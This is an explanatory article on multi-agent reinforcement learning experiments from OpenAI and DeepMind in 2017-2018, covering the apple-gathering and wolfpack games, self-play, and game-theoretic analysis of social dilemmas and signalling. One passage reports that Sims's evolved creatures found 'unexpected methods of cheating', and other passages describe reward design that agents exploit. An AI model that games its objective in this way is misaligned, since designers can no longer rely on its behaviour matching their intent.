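# Emergent cooperation and competition in multi-agent deep learning: the OpenAI and DeepMind experiments of 2017 and 2018

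## Background: learning agents in a shared world

Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs share a simulated world and each learns to act by trial and error. "Deep" refers to the neural networks that control the programs, and "reinforcement" to the numerical rewards they learn from. In 2017 and 2018, OpenAI in San Francisco and Google's DeepMind in London published a series of these experiments. Simulated wrestlers learned to tackle and duck, and agents gathering apples learned to knock each other out of the game. Teams learned to play video games against people, and groups that shared a goal and could send each other symbols developed simple codes. The researchers described much of this behaviour as emergent. The standing objection is that they also chose the world, the rewards and the training method, and that these choices may explain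 more of the behaviour than calling it emergent would imply.

### Two agents and some apples

An agent is a program that observes a simulated world, acts in it and learns from reward. In a DeepMind experiment from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), two agents share a grid with a patch of apples. At every time step, each agent receives an observation, which here is a small colour image of the squares around it, reaching 15 squares ahead. It then picks one of eight actions: step in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam. Collecting an apple earns a reward of 1, and the apple grows back after a set delay. Two hits from the beam remove the other agent for a while, but neither firing nor hitting earns a reward. The episode, one complete round of play, ends after 1,000 steps.

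An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In these experiments the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights to increase long-run reward. Later rewards count for less. Leibo and colleagues used a discount factor, γ, of 0.99 per step, so an apple ten steps away is worth about 0.90 now and one a hundred steps away about 0.37. With a much lower factor, an agent would have little reason to work toward apples that it could collect only much later.

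The set-up is a Markov game, which consists of a set of states (where the agents and apples are), a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward for each agent. The next state and the rewards depend on the current state and on all the agents' actions. Agent 1 tries to maximise the expected value of r₁(0) + γr₁(1) + γ²r₁(2) + …, where r₁(t) is its reward at step t. Agent 2's actions affect every term of that sum. The reward structure is how the agents' rewards relate. It is shared if all gain together, opposed if one gains what the other loses, and mixed otherwise. The apple game is mixed because both agents can eat at once, but each apple goes to only one of them.

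### Two ways of learning

Q-learning belongs to a family of methods that learn the value of each action. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s, and corrects it after every step: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]. The term in brackets is the reward r just received, plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation s′, minus the old estimate. Suppose an agent values a step forward at 0.5, finds an apple there worth a reward of 1, and values its best next move at 0.4. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the reward and the discounted next value add up to 1.396, which is 0.896 above the old estimate, so a learning rate α of 0.1 raises the estimate to about 0.59. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. A table of such estimates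 is impractical when every screen image counts as a separate situation. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN, which takes in the last four screen images and outputs one value per possible action. They also stored the most recent million frames of play and trained the network on random samples from them. This technique, called experience replay, reduces the correlation between training samples, since successive frames look much alike, and smooths over changes in the agent's behaviour. With the same settings for every game, the network beat earlier methods on six of seven Atari games and an expert human player on three. Each of the two apple gatherers had its own DQN.

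The other family adjusts the policy directly. A policy-gradient method lets the agent act for a while and estimates the advantage, Â, of each action it took, which is how much better or worse things went than expected. The method then shifts the network's weights along the average of ∇log π(a|s)·Â, which makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. In many versions a second network, the critic, learns to estimate the expected outcome. But the experience comes from the old policy, and too large a step away from it can ruin the agent's behaviour. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), from OpenAI, introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the step. PPO takes the ratio w of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of min(w·Â, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Â),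 usually with ε at 0.2. For an action whose old probability was 0.10, the objective then stops improving once the new probability rises above 0.12 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if it is negative. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the objective averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

### Why several learners are harder than one

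Both families were developed for a single learner in a world whose rules do not change. In such a world, table-based Q-learning provably converges to the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Adding a second learner breaks the condition that the rules stay fixed. An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment, so its environment keeps changing as they improve. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

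Suppose that early in training the second agent wanders at random and leaves the northern apples alone. The first agent learns that going north brings a high reward. The second then learns to gather too and gets there first, so going north now brings little. But the first agent's replay buffer still holds thousands of steps from the earlier period, and training on them reinforces the outdated lesson. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) expresses the problem as P(s′ | s, a, π₁, …, π_N) ≠ P(s′ | s, a, π₁′, …, π_N′) when any of the policies π differ. In other words, when another agent's policy changes, the same action in the same state leads to different probabilities for the next state.

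Policy gradients avoid the problem of stale stored experience, but they are noisy because each agent's reward also depends on the other agents' choices. Lowe and colleagues work out a toy case in which N agents each choose between two actions at random and earn a reward only if all their choices match. The chance that a single sample points the learning step in the right direction is proportional to 0.5ᴺ, so each added agent halves it.

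Agents with a common goal can also fail because they don't choose the same plan. Amato's textbook *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the case of two equally good joint plans. For example, two people meeting in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right. Each agent's own values are the same for left and right, so the two may choose different sides and collide. Amato also says it is an open question which assumptions would make independent Q-learning converge, and to what.

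Leibo and colleagues accepted all this because they wanted to describe what happens when self-interested learners meet, not to build the best learner. For that aim, they regarded the shifting environment as "a feature, not a bug". It does limit what we can conclude from one run. The learners' final behaviour depends on how they adapted to each other during training, so runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of training, can end in different behaviour.

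### Forerunners

Researchers were asking whether agents should learn alone long before deep learning. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) had hunters chase randomly moving prey on a small grid. In one version, a catch required two hunters. Independent hunters each chased a prey and failed when they picked different ones, so their results fluctuated without settling. When each hunter could also see its partner's position, joint hunting appeared, although learning began more slowly because there were far more situations to tell apart. Tan also found that extra information could hinder training when it came from a short-sighted scout. More recently, Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026) returned to predators and prey on a grid in *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*. They varied the agents' speed and stamina and found that fully independent learners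 frequently did better than centralised ones, even when every agent could see everything.

Competition first produced striking bodies and movements through simulated evolution. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* shows creatures from 1994, made of blocks, that a program had bred to swim, walk, jump or win control of a green cube. In each generation the program kept the better creatures, then copied, mutated and crossed both their bodies and their control circuits. The creatures did not learn from reward the way an agent does. In the contests for the cube, some creatures covered it and others pushed the opponent away, and counter-strategies then evolved.

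Research on board games contributed self-play, in which an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from IBM, started with random weights and learned only from games against itself. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* reports that the program reached a strong intermediate level when given only the raw board. It came close to the best human players only after Tesauro added hand-crafted features of the position. Attempts to repeat the success in chess, Go and checkers did worse, and Mnih and colleagues recall a widespread belief that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice lead a program into new positions. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined self-play with deep networks, and its success was strong evidence against that belief.

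The closest forerunner was *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), by Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues at the University of Tartu. They gave each paddle in the video game Pong its own DQN. The player who missed the ball always received −1, and the experimenters varied only the scorer's reward, ρ. When ρ was +1, the game was ordinary Pong, and the agents learned to serve quickly and win points. When ρ was −1, a lost ball hurt both players, and the agents learned to pass it back and forth horizontally for as long as they could. In the 2017 journal version, Tampuu and colleagues also report that these cooperative agents took a long time to serve. Play could bring them only penalties, so delaying the serve was the safest choice.

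### The experiments of 2017 and 2018

OpenAI and DeepMind used these elements in richer worlds and, in several cases, with far more computing power. They did some of the work with universities. Dates refer to first publication or first public showing.

| Date | Laboratory | Task | Reward structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | DeepMind | Gathering apples; hunting prey in pairs | Mixed |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | Directing partners to places with invented symbols | Shared |
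| June 2017 | OpenAI | Chasing, signalling and covering landmarks in a flat world | Shared, opposed and mixed |
| July 2017 | DeepMind | Harvesting a common stock that can run out | Mixed |
| August 2017 | OpenAI | One-against-one play in Dota 2, a battle video game | Opposed |
| September 2017 | OpenAI | Repeated prisoner's dilemma between learners that allow for each other's learning | Mixed |
| October 2017 | OpenAI | Wrestling, racing and penalty kicks with simulated bodies | Opposed |
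| March 2018 | DeepMind | Looking after a common resource, with a penalty for unequal rewards | Mixed |
| April 2018 | DeepMind | Describing objects to a partner; bargaining over items | Shared and mixed |
| June 2018 | OpenAI | Five-against-five Dota 2 | Shared within teams, opposed between them |
| July 2018 | DeepMind | Capture the flag in a first-person video game | Shared within teams, opposed between them |
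| October 2018 | DeepMind | Common-resource games, with a bonus for influencing others | Mixed |

### What "emergent" can mean

For judging these experiments, emergent behaviour is most usefully defined as behaviour that agents learn even though no term in their reward function directly rewards it. Firing the beam in the apple game is an example, because it can increase an agent's reward only by removing a rival and leaving more apples to collect. Anyone who has the reward function can check whether it directly rewards a behaviour.

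"Emergent" can also mean that the designers did not foresee the behaviour. Sims's page includes outtakes in which "unexpected methods of cheating were discovered" by the creatures. Surprise depends on the designers' expectations as much as on the agents, and it can occur with or without direct reward for the behaviour. Leibo and colleagues built the apple game to test whether scarcity would lead to conflict. It did, and although the game did not directly reward aggression, the researchers had foreseen the possibility.

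Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) make a different claim in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, the source of the wrestling and penalty kicks. They argue that competing agents can develop behaviour "far more complex than the environment itself". Their example is Go, where a few rules give rise to deep strategy because the difficulty comes from the opponent. The idea is attractive, but it is the hardest of these claims to test, since there is no agreed scale for comparing the complexity of a wrestling ring with that of a wrestler's tactics. Part of the complexity also comes from the design of the simulated humanoid body, which has 17 powered joints.

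### Where the designer's choices enter

Designers influence agents' behaviour through the environment, the reward and the training procedure. The environment determines what agents can do. Without a beam, two gatherers could compete for apples but could not remove each other, however scarce the apples were. In his cube contest, Sims started taller creatures further back because they could otherwise win by falling over onto the cube.

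Small changes to the reward can reverse the outcome, as changing the single number ρ did in Pong. Designers also use reward shaping, adding rewards for intermediate steps when the reward for final success is too rare to learn from. Bansal and colleagues rewarded their agents for basic skills such as moving forward and staying upright early in training, then phased those rewards out. Their goalkeeper also earned a bonus for a successful defence in which it touched the ball, and they kept that bonus because it made the defending look more realistic. Because touching the ball was rewarded directly, it is not emergent in the sense of arising without a specific reward, though the way the goalkeeper does it may be.

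The training procedure is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it is not part of the game's rules. It covers the learning algorithm, the discount factor, the amount of random exploration, the size of the replay buffer and the choice of opponents. Bansal and colleagues at first trained each agent against the latest version of its rival, but one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. They then drew opponents at random from older versions, keeping the bodies, the arena and the reward for winning the same. Training became more stable and the policies more robust.

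## What game theory predicts from the reward structure

Game theorists can predict a good deal about these experiments before anyone trains a network, mainly by using the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies (called policies in reinforcement learning) in which no player would gain by changing only their own. If a group of learners settles on stable strategies, we would expect those strategies to be near an equilibrium, because otherwise at least one agent could still raise its reward by changing. The equilibria depend on the reward structure, so they give a baseline for judging whether a reported behaviour is surprising.

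### Opposed rewards

Game theorists call a game with fully opposed rewards zero-sum. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. A player who always makes the same choice will lose to an opponent who notices. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each option with probability one third. Against that mixture every option averages (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0, so neither player can gain by changing. An opponent can exploit a lopsided mixture. If one player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round.

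*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) treats the equilibrium as a substitute for the best agent in games that have none. When both players have the same options, the equilibrium is an agent, or a mixture of agents, that beats or ties every other.

The same paper explains when self-play should work. Skill is transitive if every agent has a rating and the result of a match depends only on the difference between the two ratings. The Elo system used in chess makes this assumption and puts the probability that agent v beats agent w at 1/(1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))), where f is the rating and α sets the scale. With α at 1, equal ratings give 0.5 and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. At that lead, a small gain in rating changes the probability of winning about 38 times less than it does between equals, so an agent learns almost nothing from playing a much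 weaker opponent. Self-play solves this problem by supplying an opponent of matching strength at every stage.

In rock-paper-scissors, the same procedure can cycle without producing a better agent. If the first agent always plays rock, an agent trained to beat it plays paper, the next plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each agent beats its predecessor, which looks like steady progress, yet the fourth is identical to the first. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats the latest opponent also beats all the earlier ones. Training against older opponents as well weakens the cycle. An agent that faces rock and paper equally often does best by playing paper, which wins half its games and ties the rest, so it has no reason to switch to scissors yet. This is the theoretical case for drawing opponents from older versions, as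 Bansal and colleagues did with their wrestlers.

Most games contain some of each. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of this type is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which every agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that strategies that beat each other in circles are usually few at the lowest and highest levels of skill and numerous in between. A diagram with skill as height and the number of these strategies as width would have the shape of a spinning top.

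They tested the idea on nine real games, sampling about 1,000 agents per game, mostly from search programs of varying strength. They then simulated training with populations of different sizes, repeatedly replacing the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through the same strategies. Above a critical size, training reached the strongest strategies in almost all the experiments. In artificial games, a population of one was enough when skill was purely transitive, and no population was large enough when it was purely cyclic. The sample is thin, since noughts and crosses alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that differ in behaviour, and search programs may not make the same mistakes as neural networks. Still, the result is a reason to expect that large pools of opponents will help.

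Cycling is a particular risk when players move simultaneously or cannot see everything, as in wrestling or Dota 2. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess, but in other games it can oscillate and produce policies that opponents easily exploit.

Whether agents settle at an equilibrium also depends on the learning rule. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports that Q-learning with any positive amount of exploration converges in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, but can become chaotic in an altered version of the game. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning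 Awareness*, trained pairs of independent gradient learners on a repeated version of matching pennies 50 times. With exact gradients, no run ended at the equilibrium. The agents drifted to nearly fixed choices, which their opponents then learned to exploit.

### Shared rewards

When all agents receive the same reward, none of them has a motive to defect or deceive, and the best joint outcome is always an equilibrium. But there may be several best outcomes, just as two people who meet in a corridor can pass by both keeping left or both keeping right. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating the group as a single decision-maker gives the right value for the best outcome but doesn't show which of the best outcomes each agent will aim for.

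The philosopher David Lewis analysed language as a convention of the same sort. In the smallest version of his signalling game, the world is in one of two equally likely states. A sender sees the state and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and picks one of two acts, and both players earn 1 if the act fits the state. The sender has four possible rules for turning states into signals, and the receiver has four for turning signals into acts, which makes 16 combinations. Two of them succeed every time, two fail every time, and the other twelve succeed half the time. The two that always succeed differ only in whether signal A means the first state and B the second, or the reverse, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either. With ten states, ten signals and ten acts, 3,628,800 combinations always succeed.

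Lewis assumed that players would reason their way to a convention from what they all knew. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes how the philosopher Brian Skyrms replaced that reasoning with natural selection or simple learning. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) explains a common learning rule with urns. The sender has an urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball for each signal. The sender chooses a signal by drawing a ball from the current state's urn and, if the round succeeds, returns it with another of the same kind. With two signals, one success raises that signal's probability in that state from 1/2 to 2/3. The receiver does the same with an urn of acts for each signal. According to *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, this process reaches one of the two perfect codes with probability 1 in the two-state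 game. At the time, there was no such proof for larger games, and researchers relied on simulations.

If two agents share a reward and one knows something the other needs, game theory leads us to expect a working code, with meanings that vary from run to run. It gives no reason to expect a compositional code, in which symbols stand for parts of a meaning and can be recombined, because even an arbitrary code earns the full reward if it gives each state its own signal. If a compositional code appears, something other than the shared reward must explain it.

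### Mixed rewards: greed and fear

Most of DeepMind's experiments used mixed rewards, and the simplest model for these is a game in which two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Four payoffs describe it. R is the reward each player gets if both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Leibo and colleagues call the game a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

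- R > P, so mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection;
- R > S, so mutual cooperation is better than being the only cooperator;
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation is better than taking turns at exploiting each other;
- T > R or P > S, so at least one motive for defecting exists.

T − R measures greed, the gain from defecting against a cooperator. P − S measures fear, the loss from cooperating with a defector. The three classic dilemmas combine greed and fear differently.

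| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria with fixed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a reward 1 higher than cooperating whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had cooperated. In Chicken, defecting earns more only if the other player cooperates. A player who expects the other to defect does better to cooperate and get 1 instead of 0.

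In the Stag Hunt, a player's best choice depends on the probability p that the partner cooperates. Cooperating earns 4p on average and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above one half. Raising P, the payoff for mutual defection, from 1 to 2 would move that threshold to two thirds. Mutual cooperation would still be an equilibrium and pay both players more, but a player with no idea what the partner will do should defect. Game theorists call mutual defection the risk-dominant equilibrium in that case, and Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent learners tend to end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium even when another equilibrium pays everyone more.

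No single action in a simulated world counts as cooperating, so Leibo and colleagues applied the four conditions to whole policies. They replaced each payoff with the long-run reward from pairing a cooperative or defecting policy with another. A Markov game that then meets the conditions is a sequential social dilemma. They used this definition to analyse the apple game Gathering and the hunting game Wolfpack.

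### Repeated play

When the same two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, defection is no longer the only equilibrium. Tit-for-tat is the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Two players who both use it earn 3 in every round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is one third or more. At 0.99, the discount factor in the apple game, cooperating yields 300 and defecting yields 103. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation brings no gain above that threshold either, so a pair of tit-for-tat players is in equilibrium. A pair that always defects is also in equilibrium, because cooperating with a constant defector lowers a player's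 payoff from 1 to 0.

The folk theorem generalises this. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) states it using the lowest payoff that the other players can force on someone who responds as well as possible. In our Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1. If the players care enough about the future, every feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each of them more than the minimum can result from an equilibrium. Some of these combinations are unfair. For example, one player could cooperate in every round while the other defects in every second round, for averages of 1.5 and 3.5, if each would respond to any deviation by defecting permanently. We therefore cannot predict from the rewards alone whether learners will cooperate, defect or settle on an unequal outcome.

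The theorem holds only if the game has no known last round and players can see and remember what others did. If players knew which round was last, both would defect in it, then have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. The agents of Leibo and colleagues chose their actions from the current image alone, so they could retaliate only for what was still visible on the screen.

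### Talk that costs nothing

Several of the experiments gave agents a channel for cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and affect rewards only through what the listener does. Such messages can convey everything the sender knows when rewards are shared, but they are useless when rewards are fully opposed, because the listener would lose whatever the sender gained from being believed. According to a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, every equilibrium with fully opposed rewards gives both players the same payoffs as "babbling", in which messages have no connection to what the sender knows.

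*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes communication between a sender and a receiver whose interests are partly aligned. In the standard example, the sender sees a number x, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message to the receiver, who then chooses a number y. The receiver loses (y − x)² and the sender loses (y − x − b)², so the sender wants y to exceed x by b, the bias. Full honesty is not an equilibrium, because if the receiver believed the sender's reports, the sender would exaggerate.

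A vaguer code can still be an equilibrium if the sender reports only whether x is below or above some boundary a, and the receiver answers with the midpoint of that range, a/2 or (1 + a)/2. A sender who sees exactly a must be indifferent between the two reports, so the sender's preferred response, a + b, must lie halfway between the midpoints. Solving for a gives 1/2 − 2b. With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3 and the receiver answers 0.15 or 0.65. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the same game to test the honesty of language models, gives the receiver's average loss as the sum of the cubed lengths of the ranges, divided by 12. The loss here is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 for babbling and 0 for full honesty. With a bias of 0.01, the sender can distinguish up to seven ranges. With a bias of 0.25 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium.

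Babbling is an equilibrium at every level of bias, even zero. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender has no reason to make them informative, and if they are uninformative, the receiver has no reason to pay attention to them. For DeepMind's 2018 bargaining experiment, the theory suggests that selfish negotiators should benefit less from a channel whose messages don't directly affect rewards than negotiators who share their rewards.

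### Which equilibrium, if any

This analysis describes where learners could stop, but it does not establish that they will get there. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove that in some games no deterministic process that stays put at every equilibrium can converge to the equilibria from all starting points. The theorem does not cover processes with random steps, which include most reinforcement learning, so it raises doubts about the concept of equilibrium more than it predicts the outcome of any experiment.

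Askenazi-Golan and colleagues show that independent Q-learners that remember recent rounds can, with high probability, settle close to any payoff the folk theorem allows if their initial estimates are close enough to the corresponding equilibrium. Learning by itself therefore does not narrow the range of outcomes, and the initial estimates can determine which one the learners reach.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies two Q-learning players that share one table of values and remember only the last round. Only three symmetric policies are stable under this learning rule. One always defects, one cooperates only after mutual cooperation, and one, called Pavlov, cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the last round. Tit-for-tat is not stable because, after a single defection, two tit-for-tat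 players alternate between exploiting and being exploited, and with a high discount factor the player whose turn it is to retaliate would earn more by forgiving. If the initial values for cooperating are optimistic enough, the players provably move from constant defection to Pavlov. However, Foerster and colleagues found that independent gradient learners with random starting policies usually learned to defect in the same kind of dilemma.

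Learners can also do better than any equilibrium. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, put a Q-learning sender into Crawford and Sobel's game, with a receiver who always responds optimally to the sender's current policy. With no bias, babbling is unstable, because any message that happens to be slightly more common in one state draws a slightly better response there, which makes the sender use it more. In their simulations the players always obtained at least 98% of the possible benefit, but never all of it, partly because the sender's random exploration makes the receiver cautious. With a bias, the process has no stable outcome. The sender keeps exaggerating and the receiver keeps adjusting, so the meanings of the messages keep shifting. Both still did better in the simulations than in the best equilibrium that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows. However,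 the receiver in this model adapts instantly and perfectly, and a second neural network learning at the same time would not.

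## Experiments that vary scarcity and the gains from teamwork

Game theory allows several outcomes when agents' interests partly align and partly conflict, so researchers at DeepMind ran experiments. They kept the learning method fixed, changed one or two properties of a simulated world, and measured how the agents behaved after training. Leibo and colleagues did this in February 2017 with two small games, Gathering and Wolfpack. Later that year, a team that included some of the same researchers extended the approach to larger groups of agents that shared a stock of apples.

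### Scarce apples

In Gathering, the apple game described earlier, two hits from the beam "tag" the other agent, which removes it from the game for a while but doesn't directly change either agent's reward. Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples take to grow back, which controls scarcity, and how long a tagged agent stays out.

The agents were independent learners, each with a small DQN that had two hidden layers of 32 units. They began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell steadily to one in ten. Training lasted 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes. To measure aggression, the researchers counted how often the agents fired and divided by the time both were in the game. An agent on its own has no reason to fire, so long removals would otherwise have distorted the count.

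Agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or tagged agents stayed out for long, and less often when apples were plentiful or removals were brief. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where beam use changed later, it almost always rose. The incentives explain this pattern, because a rival doesn't reduce what an agent can eat if apples grow back faster than that agent can eat them. When apples are scarce, each step of the rival's absence leaves more for the agent, and a long absence makes up for the time spent aiming.

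### Hunting in pairs

In Wolfpack, two agents called wolves chase a third player, the prey. A capture happens when either wolf touches the prey, and every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. A wolf that makes the capture alone receives r_lone. If both wolves are within the radius, each receives r_team. Leibo and colleagues justify a higher r_team by imagining scavengers that might steal the carcass from a lone wolf but less easily from a pair. They varied the ratio of r_team to r_lone and the size of the radius, and measured the average number of wolves present at a capture, which lies between one and two.

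A bigger bonus and a wider radius both raised that average. To cooperate, the wolves could find each other first and then hunt together, or a wolf that found the prey could wait for its partner before closing in.

Wolfpack is weaker evidence of emergence than Gathering. Its reward function directly rewards joint captures, so only how the wolves hunted, such as waiting for a partner, arose without a specific reward. A wider radius also raises the measure automatically, because a distant wolf then counts as present even if neither wolf moves differently.

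### From policies to a payoff matrix

To establish that these games are social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues also needed values for R, P, S and T, which they estimated from trained policies. For Gathering, they labelled agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and agents trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They then drew policies from the two groups, had them play an episode against each other, and entered the rewards in a two-by-two table, the empirical payoff matrix. A match between two cooperators gives an estimate of R, one between two defectors gives P, and a mixed match gives S and T. They repeated the matches until the averages settled, and built a separate matrix for each combination of regrowth time and removal time.

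Suppose, in an invented example, that two cooperators collect 40 apples each and two defectors collect 25 each, while in a mixed match the defector collects 55 and the cooperator 10. Greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are then both 15. Mutual cooperation also yields more apples per match than taking turns at exploitation, 80 in total compared with 65, so this world contains a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Some versions of Gathering were not dilemmas, and most of the rest were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove a rival and take every apple. Fear arose because two aggressive agents take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent that meets an aggressive one never does. In Wolfpack, the cooperators were wolves trained with a high bonus and a wide radius, and the matrices included the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

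This procedure labels each agent by the world it trained in, not by what it did. Because the researchers used scarcity to pick the defectors, the matrices cannot serve as further evidence that scarcity causes defection. The only evidence for that claim is the beam counts. The two groups may also differ in more than aggression. Agents trained among scarce apples have practised finding them, and if this makes them better gatherers in a poor world, it raises both T and P, the two payoffs that defectors receive. Greed and fear would then look larger than the shooting alone would make them.

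The formal definition in the same paper allows a stricter method, which sorts policies by measured behaviour, for example by whether they fire less often than one threshold or more often than another. Beam use did differ between the training conditions, so the labels probably fit most of the Gathering policies. But the result still concerns two selected groups and doesn't show how well some other policy would do, such as one that fires only at an opponent that is taking aim.

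### Larger networks and more patient agents

In a third experiment, Leibo and colleagues changed the agents instead of the environment. They compared two network sizes, different discount factors, and replay buffers of 100,000 and one million steps.

| Change to the agents | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More beam use | Fewer lone captures |
| Higher discount factor (more patience) | More beam use | More lone captures |
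| Larger replay buffer | Less beam use | Fewer lone captures |

Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The explanation is that a larger network makes the harder skill easier to learn, and the harder skill is defecting in Gathering but cooperating in Wolfpack. In Gathering, a peaceful agent can almost ignore the other agent and head for the apples, while an aggressive one has to track a moving target, face it and time the shot. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter needs to follow only the prey, while a cooperative one must also take account of its partner.

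Both games yielded Prisoner's Dilemmas, so a theorist who knew only the payoff matrix (R, P, S and T) would have had no reason to expect opposite results. This is the paper's best argument for studying dilemmas as Markov games, where an agent must learn how to carry out a choice as well as which choice to make.

In Gathering, more patient agents, meaning those with a higher discount factor, fired more. This is the opposite of the usual result in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where patience supports cooperation because a defector loses more from future retaliation than it gains now. Leibo and colleagues suggest that patient agents fired more because aggression takes time now but brings extra apples later. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple fifty steps away is worth about 0.61 today. With 0.9 it is worth about 0.005, so the agent has almost no reason to spend time aiming. Future retaliation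 was also a weak deterrent, since the agents could not remember who had fired earlier. When apples were very abundant, even patient agents stayed peaceful. Patience also increased defection in Wolfpack, but Leibo and colleagues offer no similar explanation for that result.

The researchers argue that storing more experience of the other agent in the replay buffer helps the target of an attack more than the attacker, because dodging improves more with practice than aiming does. In Wolfpack, the extra experience gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results and did not test them separately.

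### Headlines about aggression

Press coverage concentrated on the shooting. HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* presented the work as an insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines. ScienceAlert wrote that the system becomes aggressive "when DeepMind feels like it's about to lose", but Gathering has no equivalent of losing. An agent's reward counts only its own apples, regardless of how many the other agent collects, and tagging helps only because it leaves more apples to collect. Both outlets reported that more sophisticated networks were more aggressive, and both described Wolfpack without mentioning that the larger network cooperated more there.

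Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues instead concluded in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017), a post on DeepMind's website, that a greater capacity for complex strategies can lead to more cooperation or less, depending on the situation. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* (2017) gave the same interpretation from the start, and IFLScience later corrected the alarming version of the story. The experiments support it, because the same learning rule produced agents that fired rarely or often, depending on how fast apples grew back and how long removed agents stayed out of the game.

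Other critics thought the result was trivial. Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, argues that it tells us "nothing at all", since a program that can fire a laser in a game will fire it when that helps. He is right that the designers supplied the weapon, and this is a good reply to anyone who finds the shooting sinister. But it doesn't explain why the agents fired more in some versions of the game than in others, because they had the laser in every version.

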